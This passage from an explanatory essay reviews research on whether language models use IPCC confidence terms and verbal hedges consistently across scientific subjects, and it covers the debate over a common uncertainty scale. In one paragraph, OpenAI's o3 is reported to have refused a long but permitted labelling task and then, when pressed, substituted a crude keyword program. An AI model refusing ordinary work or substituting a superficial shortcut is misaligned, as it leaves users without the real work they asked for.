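None of the nine models scored above 0.40 for uncertainty words. They all mostly chose moderate terms such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", whatever the numbers were. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suspected that the models had trouble extracting statistics from a list of 100 values, so they reran the test with the most probable value and the degree of clustering stated in the prompt, but no model improved. They conclude that the models have difficulty choosing the word rather than doing the arithmetic.

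Some of the low scores, however, are due to how the test defines uncertainty. It ranks predictions by a "prior sample size", which works roughly like the number of past observations behind a prediction. But the spread of the estimates also depends on where they are centred, because estimates near 0 or 100% have less room to vary. A prediction centred on 95% with a sample size of 50 has a standard deviation, a common measure of spread, of 3.5 percentage points. For a prediction centred on 45% with a sample size of 150, the standard deviation is 4.0 points. The prediction at 45% is therefore more certain by sample size but less certain by spread. A model that sees only the 100 numbers could reasonably judge certainty by spread. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues ranked predictions by spread instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

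The test also contained no very uncertain predictions. The widest had a standard deviation of about 7 points, so "completely uncertain" would have been a strange way to describe any of them, yet a model lost marks for never using it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that their score may penalize sensible restraint. GPT-5.4's 0.37 is therefore weak evidence that large models cannot describe uncertainty. It also isn't evidence about confidence in the IPCC's sense, because a list of numbers contains no information about the quality of studies or the agreement among scientists.

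### Guessing the level that experts chose

Confidence levels are not defined numerically, so researchers test models against the levels that experts chose. They take a published IPCC sentence, hide its confidence level and ask the model to guess it. *ClimateX* did this in June 2023, using 300 test sentences from a set of 8,094 drawn from the three working groups' latest reports. OpenAI's GPT-4 guessed 44% of the levels correctly, or 47% when the prompt included four solved examples. Three people without expertise in climate science got 36%, and random guessing among four levels would give 25%. *ClimateX* leaves out findings with "very low confidence" because they are so rare. All three models in the study rated low- and medium-confidence findings too high on average, and they almost never answered that they did not know.

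The errors differed between working groups. *ClimateX* numbers the levels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high" and reports how far a model's average guess lies above or below the experts' average. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 was 0.22 of a level too high on Working Group I findings and 0.15 too low on findings from the other two groups. These errors nearly cancelled out, so GPT-3.5 looked almost unbiased overall. GPT-4 was 0.26 too high for Working Group I and about right for the others.

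These figures might mean that the models apply a more generous standard to physics, but they might equally mean that the experts' standards differ. If Working Groups II and III assign higher confidence levels than Working Group I to findings that sound equally well supported, a model with a single standard would produce the same pattern. The InterAcademy Council's criticism of Working Group II for giving "high confidence" to thinly supported claims makes the second explanation plausible, though it concerned the much earlier 2007 report.

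For the same reason, two careful author teams would not always give the same finding the same level, so the experts' levels are an unreliable answer key. Nobody has tested how many of the 300 levels other IPCC authors would guess correctly. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether 47% is far below what is achievable.

### Does longer reasoning help?

The *ClimateX* team repeated the test on newer systems in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), concentrating on reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The best of these, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 48.7% right, hardly more than GPT-4 scored two years earlier when given examples. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reached 53.7% after training on the other *ClimateX* sentences. It could not look up any studies, so it presumably learned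 how IPCC authors tend to word findings at each confidence level.

A model can evidently get much of its score on this test from the wording alone, without weighing any evidence. OpenAI's o3 model refused to label 300 sentences, on the grounds that the task was too long. When Lacombe and colleagues insisted, it wrote a short program that labelled a sentence "high" if it contained "very likely", "medium" if it contained "suggest" and "low" if it contained "unlikely". The program got 40.7% right, which beat the non-experts, even though it confuses the IPCC's likelihood scale with its confidence scale, and authors can have high confidence that something is unlikely.

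Lacombe and colleagues also varied how many tokens (words or pieces of words) Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, could use for reasoning. Without reasoning, it guessed 41.7% of the IPCC confidence levels correctly. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a limit between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The guesses also became more overconfident, with average confidence rising from 6% above the experts' average without reasoning to 21% above it at 384 tokens.

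The researchers also tested whether this held outside climate science, using 1,053 classifications by the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The agency sorts substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "probably not carcinogenic". Gemini 2.5 Flash got 66.9% of the classifications right without reasoning. With reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 62% and its overconfidence more than doubled.

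The study's title is somewhat stronger than these results justify. The early gain in accuracy was only ten more correct answers out of 300 sentences and could easily be chance. The later drop of 28 correct answers from the peak is more convincing, but accuracy returned to its starting level at the largest budget, and Lacombe and colleagues ran the full range of budgets on only one model. That model and the others in both studies have since been superseded. The safest conclusion is that extra reasoning did not reliably help and, at moderate lengths, made this model overconfident in two fields.

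The cancer groups are also not a clean scale of confidence. "Not classifiable" stands between "possibly carcinogenic" and "probably not carcinogenic", although it means that adequate evidence is lacking rather than expressing a degree of belief. The groups don't measure the size of a risk either. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues recall that many people were alarmed in 2015 when the agency put processed meat in its top group, largely because the announcement did not separate the strength of the evidence from the size of the danger. High scores on both the cancer list and IPCC sentences would therefore not show that a model uses the same standard of evidence for both.

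### Had the models already read the reports?

IPCC reports are public and widely quoted, so a model may have seen a test sentence and its confidence level during training. *ClimateX* contains some evidence of this. Working Group I's report appeared before GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and the other two working groups' reports appeared afterwards. *ClimateX* measures how far a model's average guess rises when the experts' level rises by one step, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the model cannot tell the levels apart. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.44 on sentences from Working Group I's report and 0.19 on sentences from the other two.

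Memory would explain this gap, but so would the subject, because the older report is also the only one about physics. If the model remembered the sentences, the test is weak evidence of how it would rate a new finding. If it had learned more about atmospheric physics than about adaptation and mitigation, its ratings would be less reliable in some fields than in others, which is the problem the IPCC's common vocabulary was meant to prevent. Memory cannot fully explain the later results, because Gemini 2.5 came out well after all three reports and still got more than half of the levels wrong without a search engine.

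With a search engine, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to the right evidence. A simpler explanation is that the test sentences come from online reports, which print the confidence level in brackets at the end of each sentence, so a search for the sentence may well return the answer. They report no check for this. Copying the official level is right when a reader asks what the IPCC concluded, but it doesn't help an author who is assessing 40 new papers and has no official level to copy.

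Lacombe and colleagues suggest testing models on unpublished research, or training models with and without the reports and comparing them. The IPCC's special report on cities will soon provide suitable material, because its rated findings will be new to any model that was trained before its release and cannot search the web.

### Hedges in summaries

A rule for authors does not bind readers, and Buck and colleagues note that people already use chatbots to interpret IPCC text. The most relevant evidence on how chatbots handle such text comes from summaries of ordinary research papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals did, even when the prompt explicitly asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o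 and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases.

A summary overgeneralises if it turns "the drug reduced pain in 60 older patients" into "the drug reduces pain". The new sentence covers everybody, so it needs much better evidence, but the reader can't tell that the evidence is still 60 people. This can happen even when the original has no hedging word, such as "probably", for the model to drop. An IPCC finding can lose its conditions just as easily if a projection for one emissions scenario becomes an unconditional statement about the future.

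Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in this test, so it isn't safe to assume that the problem will disappear by itself. But the percentages should not be applied to current systems, because developers have since replaced the models that Peters and Chin-Yee name in their main results, including ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trend may also have reversed.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend lower temperature settings, among other remedies. This would make summaries more repeatable, but a model can repeat the same mistake. In the experiment by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, most of the smaller models gave more consistent answers at low temperatures but put their words in a slightly worse order.

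IPCC findings pose a further difficulty when several defined terms apply to one number. In Working Group I's latest estimate of climate sensitivity, for example, the range of 2 to 5°C is "very likely", but confidence in the upper limit is only medium. A chatbot might write that doubling carbon dioxide "will probably warm the planet by 2 to 5°C". "Probably" has no official definition, and most readers would take it to mean less than the intended 90%. The chatbot's sentence also leaves out the medium confidence in the upper limit, which makes that limit seem better understood than it is.

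A model could also swap terms between the confidence and likelihood scales. If it rewrites "high confidence" as "very likely", it adds a probability of at least 90% that no author estimated. Most findings about impacts and mitigation have a confidence level and no likelihood, so this error would affect Working Groups II and III far more than Working Group I. Readers of the summaries might then believe that all three groups had calculated probabilities. It is unclear how often current models make such changes. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad the conclusions were, but there seems to be no comparable count of changes to the IPCC's own terms.

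Buck and colleagues warn that AI intermediaries could dilute the IPCC's carefully chosen language about uncertainty, and they ask whether the IPCC should offer an official chatbot to prevent bad interpretations. A chatbot that only reproduced whole paragraphs would work like an improved search function and leave the certainty terms unchanged, though Buck and colleagues still see some risk of invented text. A system that retrieves passages and then composes an answer can link to its sources but may misstate them. It would also add its own hedges, and a reader could not easily tell a "likely" defined by Working Group I from one added by the model.

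The confusion would be worse if rival reports appeared. In one of Buck and colleagues' thought experiments about the future, groups with political or scientific agendas use AI to produce "shadow versions" of an assessment from the same literature. Such reports would probably borrow the IPCC's vocabulary, since models have learned it from the published volumes. But no author team would have rated the evidence behind each term, and sceptical readers would have no traceable account to check.

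## Do a model's own hedges change meaning from one subject to another?

In the tests by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, language models chose terms from a prescribed list to describe a probability they were given. A model that drafts or summarises text usually has no such list or probability. It writes "probably", "I believe" or "as far as I know" without a published definition, and the reader can't see a probability behind the words.

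If a model's answers containing "probably" were right 70% of the time in every subject, its users could learn that figure and rely on it, even if most people take "probably" to mean something else. Researchers have checked for this consistency by comparing a model's hedged answers either with the correct answers or with the model's other answers to the same question.

### Hedge accuracy and the odds of being right

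Hedge accuracy is the share of a model's answers containing a given hedge that are correct. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, call it "marker confidence" and define it for one hedge *w*, one model and one set of questions:

hedge accuracy(*w*) = (1 / *n*) × Σ correct(*q*)

The sum is over the *n* questions the model answered with hedge *w*, and correct(*q*) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers and 150 of them are right, the hedge accuracy of "fairly certain" is 75%.

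This figure can change between subjects even when the model's habits stay the same. Imagine a model that answers 90% of physics questions correctly but only 60% of policy questions. In both subjects it puts "likely" into 20% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so the word is a real sign of doubt. Per 1,000 questions, the counts are:

| | Physics | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 600 |
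| Right answers with "likely" | 180 | 120 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong answers with "likely" | 40 | 160 |
| Hedge accuracy of "likely" | 180 of 220, or 82% | 120 of 280, or 43% |

The reason is easier to see in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The model's overall odds of being right are 9 to 1 in physics and 1.5 to 1 in policy. Because "likely" is half as common in right answers as in wrong ones, answers marked "likely" have half those odds, or 4.5 to 1 (82%) in physics and 0.75 to 1 (43%) in policy. On the IPCC's scale, the model's "likely" would mean "likely" in physics and "about as likely as not" in policy.

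For "likely" to mean 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, in both subjects, the word would have to multiply the odds that an answer is right by one third in physics and by two in policy. A physics answer with "likely" would then be less reliable than the model's average physics answer, while a policy answer with "likely" would be more reliable than its average policy answer. To keep the meaning constant, the model has to adjust when it uses the word in each subject, which requires some idea of how often it is right in each.

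### Seven models on seven question sets

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five smaller open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Three of their seven question sets covered general knowledge and common sense, and the other four covered school mathematics, medicine, law and a mixture of exam subjects. They prompted each model to give its answer and add exactly one hedge of its own choice.

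The researchers measured how often the model was right when it used each hedge on one batch of questions, then used that figure to predict its accuracy when it used the same hedge on another batch. The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points when both batches came from the same question set and 17.7 points when they came from different sets.

| Model | Error within a set | Error across sets | Rank correlation of hedges |
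|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.7 | 17.2 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.7 | 20.4 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 23.6 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.6 | 24.8 | 0.11 |

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. These numbers had an average error of 16.6 points, twice the hedges' error within a set and slightly less than their error across sets. The within-set comparison favors the hedges because the researchers used that set's answer key to give each hedge its value but did not adjust the models' numbers.

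Chance does not explain much of the drift. The main analysis of individual hedges included any hedge that a model had used at least ten times, and a hedge's accuracy is uncertain by about 23 percentage points when it is measured from only ten answers. But when Liu and colleagues kept only hedges with at least 100 uses, the drift was still about 23% of a hedge's average accuracy.

The results partly fit the invented example. When a model did better on a question set overall, the answers it gave with a particular hedge were usually more accurate too, with an average correlation of 0.76. What a hedge means therefore seems to depend largely on how hard the questions are for the model.

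But the example also implies that hedges should keep their order. If "probably" always halves the odds and "possibly" always quarters them, answers with "probably" will be right more often than answers with "possibly" in every subject. Liu and colleagues found that the order barely carried over between sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). The models must have changed how they used hedges as well as how often they were right. Some of the reordering matters less than it seems to, because the accuracies of different hedges were close together and a small shift could swap two of them.

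Difficulty can change the order of a model's hedges even within one subject. Liu and colleagues compared the school mathematics questions with a harder mathematics set and found rank correlations of 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.26 for Mistral 7B. Both are higher than the models' averages across subjects, but still low. A team that checks a model's hedges on textbook hydrology therefore can't assume that the results hold for open research questions in the field.

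Liu and colleagues unfairly count it as a failure of the models that hardly any hedge had an accuracy below 10%, on the grounds that models should be able to express extreme doubt. All the questions offered a choice of answers, and three of the sets were yes-or-no, so random guessing would get half of those right. To fall below 10%, a model would have to pick answers it had good reason to think were wrong.

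### Internal confidence

A hedge might be a poor guide to the truth and still be an honest report of how sure the model is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility by estimating the model's certainty from its own repeated answers. They asked each question 20 more times and had another model judge whether each new answer was consistent with the original sentence. The internal confidence of a sentence *s* is then:

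c(*s*) = 1 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₂₀) / 20

Each *x* is 0 if the new answer agrees with the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it, and 0.5 if the judge cannot tell. If five of the 20 answers contradict the sentence and the rest agree, its internal confidence is 0.75. The internal confidence of a hedge *w* is the average over all *S* sentences that contain it:

C(*w*) = (1 / *S*) × Σ c(*s*)

This measure needs no answer key, but it doesn't show whether the model is right. A model that gives the same wrong answer 21 times gets an internal confidence of 1.

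Liu and Cohan applied it to 13 models and 11 question sets, which included obscure trivia, school science, common misconceptions, and exercises in logic and language. The table shows the results for four hedges used by Qwen3-32B, an open model, on five of the sets.

| Hedge | SimpleQA (hard trivia) | PopQA (trivia on people and works) | HaluEval (spotting false claims) | MMLU (mixed exams) | SciQ (school science) |
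|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

"Likely" ranged from 0.57 on hard trivia to 0.96 on school science. The model was also far more confident in a "possibly" answer on school science than in a "probably" answer on hard trivia. A reader going only by the hedges would have ranked those two answers in the wrong order.

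To measure drift, Liu and Cohan compared the average internal confidence behind a hedge in one batch of questions with the internal confidence of single sentences containing the same hedge in another batch. For GPT-5, the average gap was 0.11 when both batches came from the same set and 0.26 when they came from different sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap rose only from 0.08 to 0.12.

These gaps include ordinary variation between sentences, which would exist even if every hedge had a fixed average. For example, GPT-5 once said it was "not completely sure" who wrote the first episode of the television series *Lost*. Its internal confidence in that sentence was 0.80, but the average for "not completely sure" on the same question set was 0.26.

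Gemini 3.1 Pro's small gap is only partly reassuring, because its choice of hedge conveyed little about how sure it was. Within a question set, the spread in internal confidence between its hedges was 8% of the average, half as much as for GPT-5. A model that repeated every answer word for word would show no drift, because its internal confidence would be 1 for every hedge in every subject, but its hedges would convey nothing about how sure it was.

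### Why do the two papers seem to disagree on rank order?

Liu and colleagues found that the order of hedges hardly carried over between question sets. Liu and Cohan found rank correlations of 0.68 or more for 11 of their 13 models. This apparent conflict comes largely from sentences with no hedge at all.

Both teams treated "no hedge" as another hedge. Liu and Cohan's prompt allowed at most one hedge per sentence, so a model could omit it when it was sure. Models tended to have high internal confidence in their unhedged sentences, which kept the top of the ranking stable. Liu and colleagues had required a hedge in every answer, so unhedged answers were presumably too rare to have the same effect.

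When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models.

| Model | Error within a set | Error across sets | Rank correlation, with unhedged sentences | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
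| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

A single stable item can raise a rank correlation a lot when the list is short. Suppose a model uses four hedges, and their order in one subject is unrelated to their order in another. The expected correlation is 0. If "no hedge" is added as a fifth item and comes first in both subjects, the expected correlation rises to 0.5, even though the order of the four hedges is still unrelated between subjects.

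Without the unhedged sentences, the average correlation across all 13 models drops from 0.73 to 0.39, which is much closer to the 0.21 of Liu and colleagues but still higher. Liu and Cohan tested newer models and ranked the hedges by how often a model repeats itself, which may be more stable than how often it is right. They also averaged the correlations with a transformation that gives more weight to high values, so that 0.2 and 0.9 average 0.68 instead of 0.55.

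The two papers therefore agree that, in most of these models, the difference between hedging and not hedging is fairly reliable across subjects, but the differences between "probably", "likely" and "possibly" are not. The exceptions are Llama 3.3 70B and the small Qwen3-1.7B, whose hedges kept their order well even when unhedged sentences were left out, though it is unclear why.

### Do stronger models drift less?

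Both teams found that a model's hedges generally do change meaning from one subject to another. Liu and colleagues report that models with higher average accuracy tended to have hedges that drifted less (a correlation of −0.88) and kept a more stable order (0.75). With only seven models, the second correlation is barely distinguishable from zero.

The first figure is also partly due to how they measured drift. They divided the spread of a hedge's accuracy across sets by its average accuracy. A spread of 10 points therefore counts as 20% drift when the average is 50%, but only 12.5% when the average is 80%. As a result, more accurate models get lower drift scores even when their hedges vary just as much.

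In Liu and Cohan's results, the trend is clearest in the Qwen3 family, where the error across sets falls steadily from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.13 for the largest. Over all 13 models, accuracy has a correlation of −0.53 with this error and 0.33 with stable rank order. Liu and Cohan call these results statistically significant, but with 13 models a correlation normally has to exceed about 0.55 in magnitude to be significant.

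GPT-5 doesn't fit this pattern. Its error across sets was 0.26, the same as for GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in its family, and worse than GPT-5 Mini's 0.19. But by another of Liu and Cohan's measures, GPT-5 was the most stable of the three. That measure covers only hedges that a model used in every question set, whereas the error across sets gives rare and common hedges equal weight. GPT-5 may therefore have used its common hedges fairly consistently and its rarer ones erratically.

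There is also reason to expect less drift from a strong model, even if it hedges no better than a weak one. Suppose a model answers 97% of physics questions and 92% of policy questions correctly, and "likely" again halves the odds. The hedge accuracy of "likely" is then 94% in physics and 85% in policy, a gap of 9 points instead of 39. The gap is smaller because the questions in both subjects are easy for this model. It could widen again on questions the model finds hard, which are common in scientific assessments.

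Accuracy does not guarantee good calibration either. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) asked 15 leading models for numerical confidence on 200 unpublished questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a well-calibrated guesser would. The benchmark tested numerical rather than verbal confidence, and its questions (spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, word lookup and unanswerable questions) are very different from the subject matter of an assessment.

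### Comparing academic subjects

The question sets in both Liu papers differ in format and difficulty as well as subject. Some contain yes-or-no questions, others have questions with four or five options or none, and some are much harder than others. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, made a cleaner comparison by using only MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. They asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 100 questions from each of a range of subject areas.

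They scored each model's hedging, with 1 meaning that it used strong words such as "definitely" only in right answers and weak words such as "maybe" only in wrong ones, and −1 meaning the reverse. They report "drastic differences" between subjects for the same model, both in this score and in the calibration of stated percentages. Whether the models expressed confidence in words, numbers, both or neither also varied by subject. Some of the differences are probably due to chance. If a model used strong or weak words in half of its 100 answers, its accuracy on those answers would be uncertain by up to 14 percentage points either way.

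Ulmer and colleagues also had the same models answer the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee talking to a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. Calibration again varied drastically. Since the questions were identical, their difficulty cannot have been the main cause. This supports the conclusion from the rank orders that models change how they use hedges as well as how often they are right.

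A model's hedges may change meaning between subjects partly because of the text it learned from. Ulmer and colleagues counted hedges in news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and old books, and found a different mix in each. The hedges that were frequent in these texts also tended to be frequent in the models' answers. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because their word list includes "will", "should" and "can", which are common in almost any English text.

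Claim strength and hedging also vary by academic field. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (May 2026) uses a language model to rate the strength of claims in abstracts from journals in different fields. Claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. Hedges appeared in nearly all abstracts in most fields, but less often in a mathematics journal and an electronics journal.

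A model trained on such text could learn to write "may" because the topic is social policy, whether or not it is unsure of the particular answer. Readers could then infer less from the hedge about whether the answer is right. In the invented example, if the model wrote "likely" in 40% of its policy answers regardless of whether they were right, answers with and without "likely" would both be right 60% of the time.

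Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, show that the same way of interpreting a model's hedges can work in one subject and fail in another. They collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 hedges and used them to predict which of GPT-4o's answers were right. The method beat two standard ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on school science questions, but it did worse than chance on school mathematics, where confidently worded answers were, if anything, more often wrong.

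Duan and colleagues then replaced the human values with values fitted to each model's own right and wrong answers. If every answer contains one hedge, the best-fitting value for a hedge is its hedge accuracy, apart from some smoothing that brings the values of similar hedges closer together. But a single value per hedge cannot account for differences between subjects. In the invented example, with equal numbers of physics and policy questions, the fitted value of "likely" would be 60%, which is 22 points too low for physics and 17 too high for policy.

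### Newer models that nobody told to hedge

Both Liu papers tell the model to hedge, which most users never do. In *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues asked five open models for accurate and concise answers but did not tell them whether to hedge. The models, which included Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, answered 142 questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing.

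Models rarely hedged even where they needed to, and 75.3% of their wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were right 36% of the time, compared with about 56% for all attempted answers. The odds of being right were therefore roughly 0.45 times as high for hedged answers as for all attempted answers, close to the halving in the invented example.

The models also got specialist questions wrong more often (57.4%) than general ones (34.0%). Sadi and colleagues do not report hedge accuracy separately for the two groups. If hedging changed the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in both groups, hedged answers would be right about 46% of the time on general questions and 25% on specialist ones. A team would need to know whether the effect is the same, but nobody seems to have measured it for these models.

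Two features of the study limit what it can show about differences between subjects. More than half of the "specialist" questions come from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, so the models may have had trouble with the misconceptions rather than with specialist knowledge. Sadi and colleagues also counted only expressions such as "I think" and "might" as hedges. They grouped "likely", the word that matters most in an IPCC report, with plain statements, so their figures for hedges don't cover it.

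*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026) includes a still newer model, Anthropic's Sonnet 5. It lists as a limitation that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields, but its tests did not measure this. The short-answer test kept only 99 questions per model.

### Limits of the evidence

These results come mainly from short questions with known answers. An assessment chapter weighs conflicting studies over several pages, and a finding such as "adaptation limits will become more common" has no known answer to check against. A drafted paragraph may also express doubt through conditions and exceptions spread over several sentences, which a count of hedges misses. Liu and Cohan limited most answers to 256 tokens and discarded sentences with more than one hedge.

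They also turned off extended reasoning wherever the model allowed it. That may matter for GPT-5 in particular. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that its hedges were substantially better calibrated when it could reason before answering.

Tao and colleagues also measured how much an instruction to hedge changes a model's calibration. They converted each model's wording into the confidence a human reader would take from it and compared this with the model's accuracy on hard trivia. With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's average calibration error fell from 54 percentage points to 20, while GPT-5's barely changed, from 47.1 to 46.7. A model's hedges under test conditions may therefore be very similar to its ordinary ones or very different, and the only way to find out is to test that model with and without the instruction. Liu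 and Cohan compared two prompts and found little difference in drift, but both prompts asked for hedges.

None of the question sets was designed around the fields an IPCC report covers. The two Liu papers cover medicine, law, school science and a lot of trivia, but they give no separate results for ecology, economics or climate policy. The gap between 82% and 43% in the invented example illustrates how large the drift could be, but no one has measured it for these subjects.

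Both Liu papers study hedges only in English, but IPCC authors read papers in many languages and the panel publishes translations of its summaries. A model's answers marked "probablemente" in Spanish could be right more or less often than those marked "probably" in English, even when the questions are the same.

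## Should one scale serve every field, and does the IPCC's experience carry over to models?

When a model's "probably" is right more often in one subject than in another, it can mislead readers who compare the two. This is a fault only if physics, ecology and economics should share a vocabulary for confidence. IPCC authors and outside scholars have debated this question for about two decades, and their arguments help decide what to require of a model.

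### The case for shared terms

A government deciding how fast to cut emissions needs to know how much the planet will warm, what damage that will do and what the cuts will cost. Each answer comes from a different IPCC working group. If "high confidence" means strong evidence in one report and weak evidence in another, the government will give the weakly supported findings too much weight.

Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues, who had all worked on the 2010 note, argue for a common framework in *The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties* (2011). They say that casual terms can mean different things in different disciplines and languages. Findings also build on one another across the IPCC's working groups, and a reader can follow the chain from a change in rainfall to the flood damage only if both groups use the same terms.

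They didn't expect every group to use every scale equally. They doubted that Working Group III would have much basis for likelihoods, because economic models are hard to check. Economists disagree about which features of past development a model should reproduce, and over what region and period. Climate policy models also compare a world with the policy to one without it, and nobody can observe both. Even a perfect fit to the past would not show which model is right.

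Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore suggest running several economic models on the same question and tracing why their results differ. Matching results can support a higher rating for agreement, though all the models may have left out the same feedback. A common framework can thus allow for different kinds of evidence. In the 2010 note itself, Mastrandrea and colleagues expected each working group to add more specific guidance, as long as it fitted the common approach.

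### Human choice

In *Agreeing to disagree*, Swart, Bernstein and colleagues (2008) defend the differences that the 2010 note was meant to reduce. Three of the four had contributed to Working Group III's 2007 report, and they argue from their own experience and from IPCC documents. Physical scientists often have long, worldwide series of measurements. Working Group II's data tend to cover shorter periods and fewer places, and linking a change in an ecosystem to the climate requires many assumptions. Social scientists rarely have repeated, controlled experiments, and sometimes a narrative is the best description of what they know.

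People also act on goals, which makes their future harder to predict from their past. Swart and colleagues give the example of American cars. Engines became steadily more efficient, but fuel use did not fall accordingly because the gains went into larger, more powerful and more luxurious vehicles. An engineer could have forecast engine efficiency well and still been wrong about emissions.

A forecast about people can change its own outcome, for instance if a government reads that emissions will probably double and passes a law to prevent it. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), written mostly by IPCC authors, recounts a dispute over the panel's emissions scenarios of 2000, which described how the world might develop under stated assumptions. Some scientists wanted the scenario team to give each scenario a probability or to name the most likely one. The team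 refused, partly because people's expectations affect how technology and society develop.

Swart and colleagues agree with the refusal to assign probabilities to the six scenarios. A probability would have turned each scenario into a forecast, which the team had not set out to make. But without probabilities, readers may treat the scenarios as equally probable or pick the one that suits them. Swart and colleagues would accept rough levels of plausibility as a compromise.

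They recommend that Working Group II avoid the likelihood scale except when quoting Working Group I, and that all groups prefer qualitative terms for findings that depend on complex models or human choices. *Uncertainty management in the IPCC*, a short statement of the same position, rejects bringing every group onto "one party line".

Like the other camp, Swart and colleagues want the vocabulary for confidence and probability to stay the same across working groups and reports, so that "likely" doesn't mean 66% in physics and 50% in economics. The two camps disagree about how far each working group should set its own policy on which scale to use.

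The 2010 revision also answered part of the objection by letting authors state their confidence without a number. Conditional findings answer some of the rest, provided the condition includes the human choice. For example, whether better engines will reduce emissions depends on what buyers want. But an author might well attach a likelihood to the claim that emissions will fall if manufacturers use the engines to save fuel, and discuss separately whether manufacturers will do so.

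### What a common scale leaves out

Adler and Hirsch Hadorn (2014), in *The IPCC and treatment of uncertainties*, reviewed the published criticism of the guidance note and found that critics emphasized the procedure and purpose of the ratings more than the range of fields they have to cover. They warn that authors may leave out relevant information because they cannot attach a degree of certainty to it, in a passage that Curry (2014) quotes in *IPCC and treatment of uncertainties*, on a blog critical of the IPCC. They would like the panel to agree on "a plurality of relevant, even controversial positions" instead of a single one.

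IPCC authors normally have to rate a finding before it can count as "key". *Uncertainty (2022)*, a chapter in a book about the IPCC, says this pushes aside small anthropological studies, Indigenous knowledge and the social sciences that interpret what events mean to people. Authors can rate the evidence and agreement for such work without giving a probability, but the evidence rating depends partly on the amount of evidence, so a study of one village may get "limited" however good it is.

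Some contributors who answered the survey by Kause and colleagues had similar doubts. One used only the evidence and agreement ratings because they could not be "squashed into a single confidence statement". Another, writing about social science and engineering, thought the task was often "exposing or elaborating different perspectives". This is a limit of any certainty scale. If two schools of economists disagree because they value future generations differently, authors should describe the disagreement, because "medium confidence" would suggest that the problem was a shortage of data.

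A list of approved terms also gives governments something to dispute. *Uncertainty* describes a 2021 session in which delegates debated particular certainty terms, although IPCC authors had said in interviews that this was rare. Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to the word "dominant" because it was not among the IPCC's defined terms. It also argued that "more than 50%" corresponds to "likely" rather than "very likely", but neither term starts at 50% in the IPCC's table.

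### Simpler or different systems

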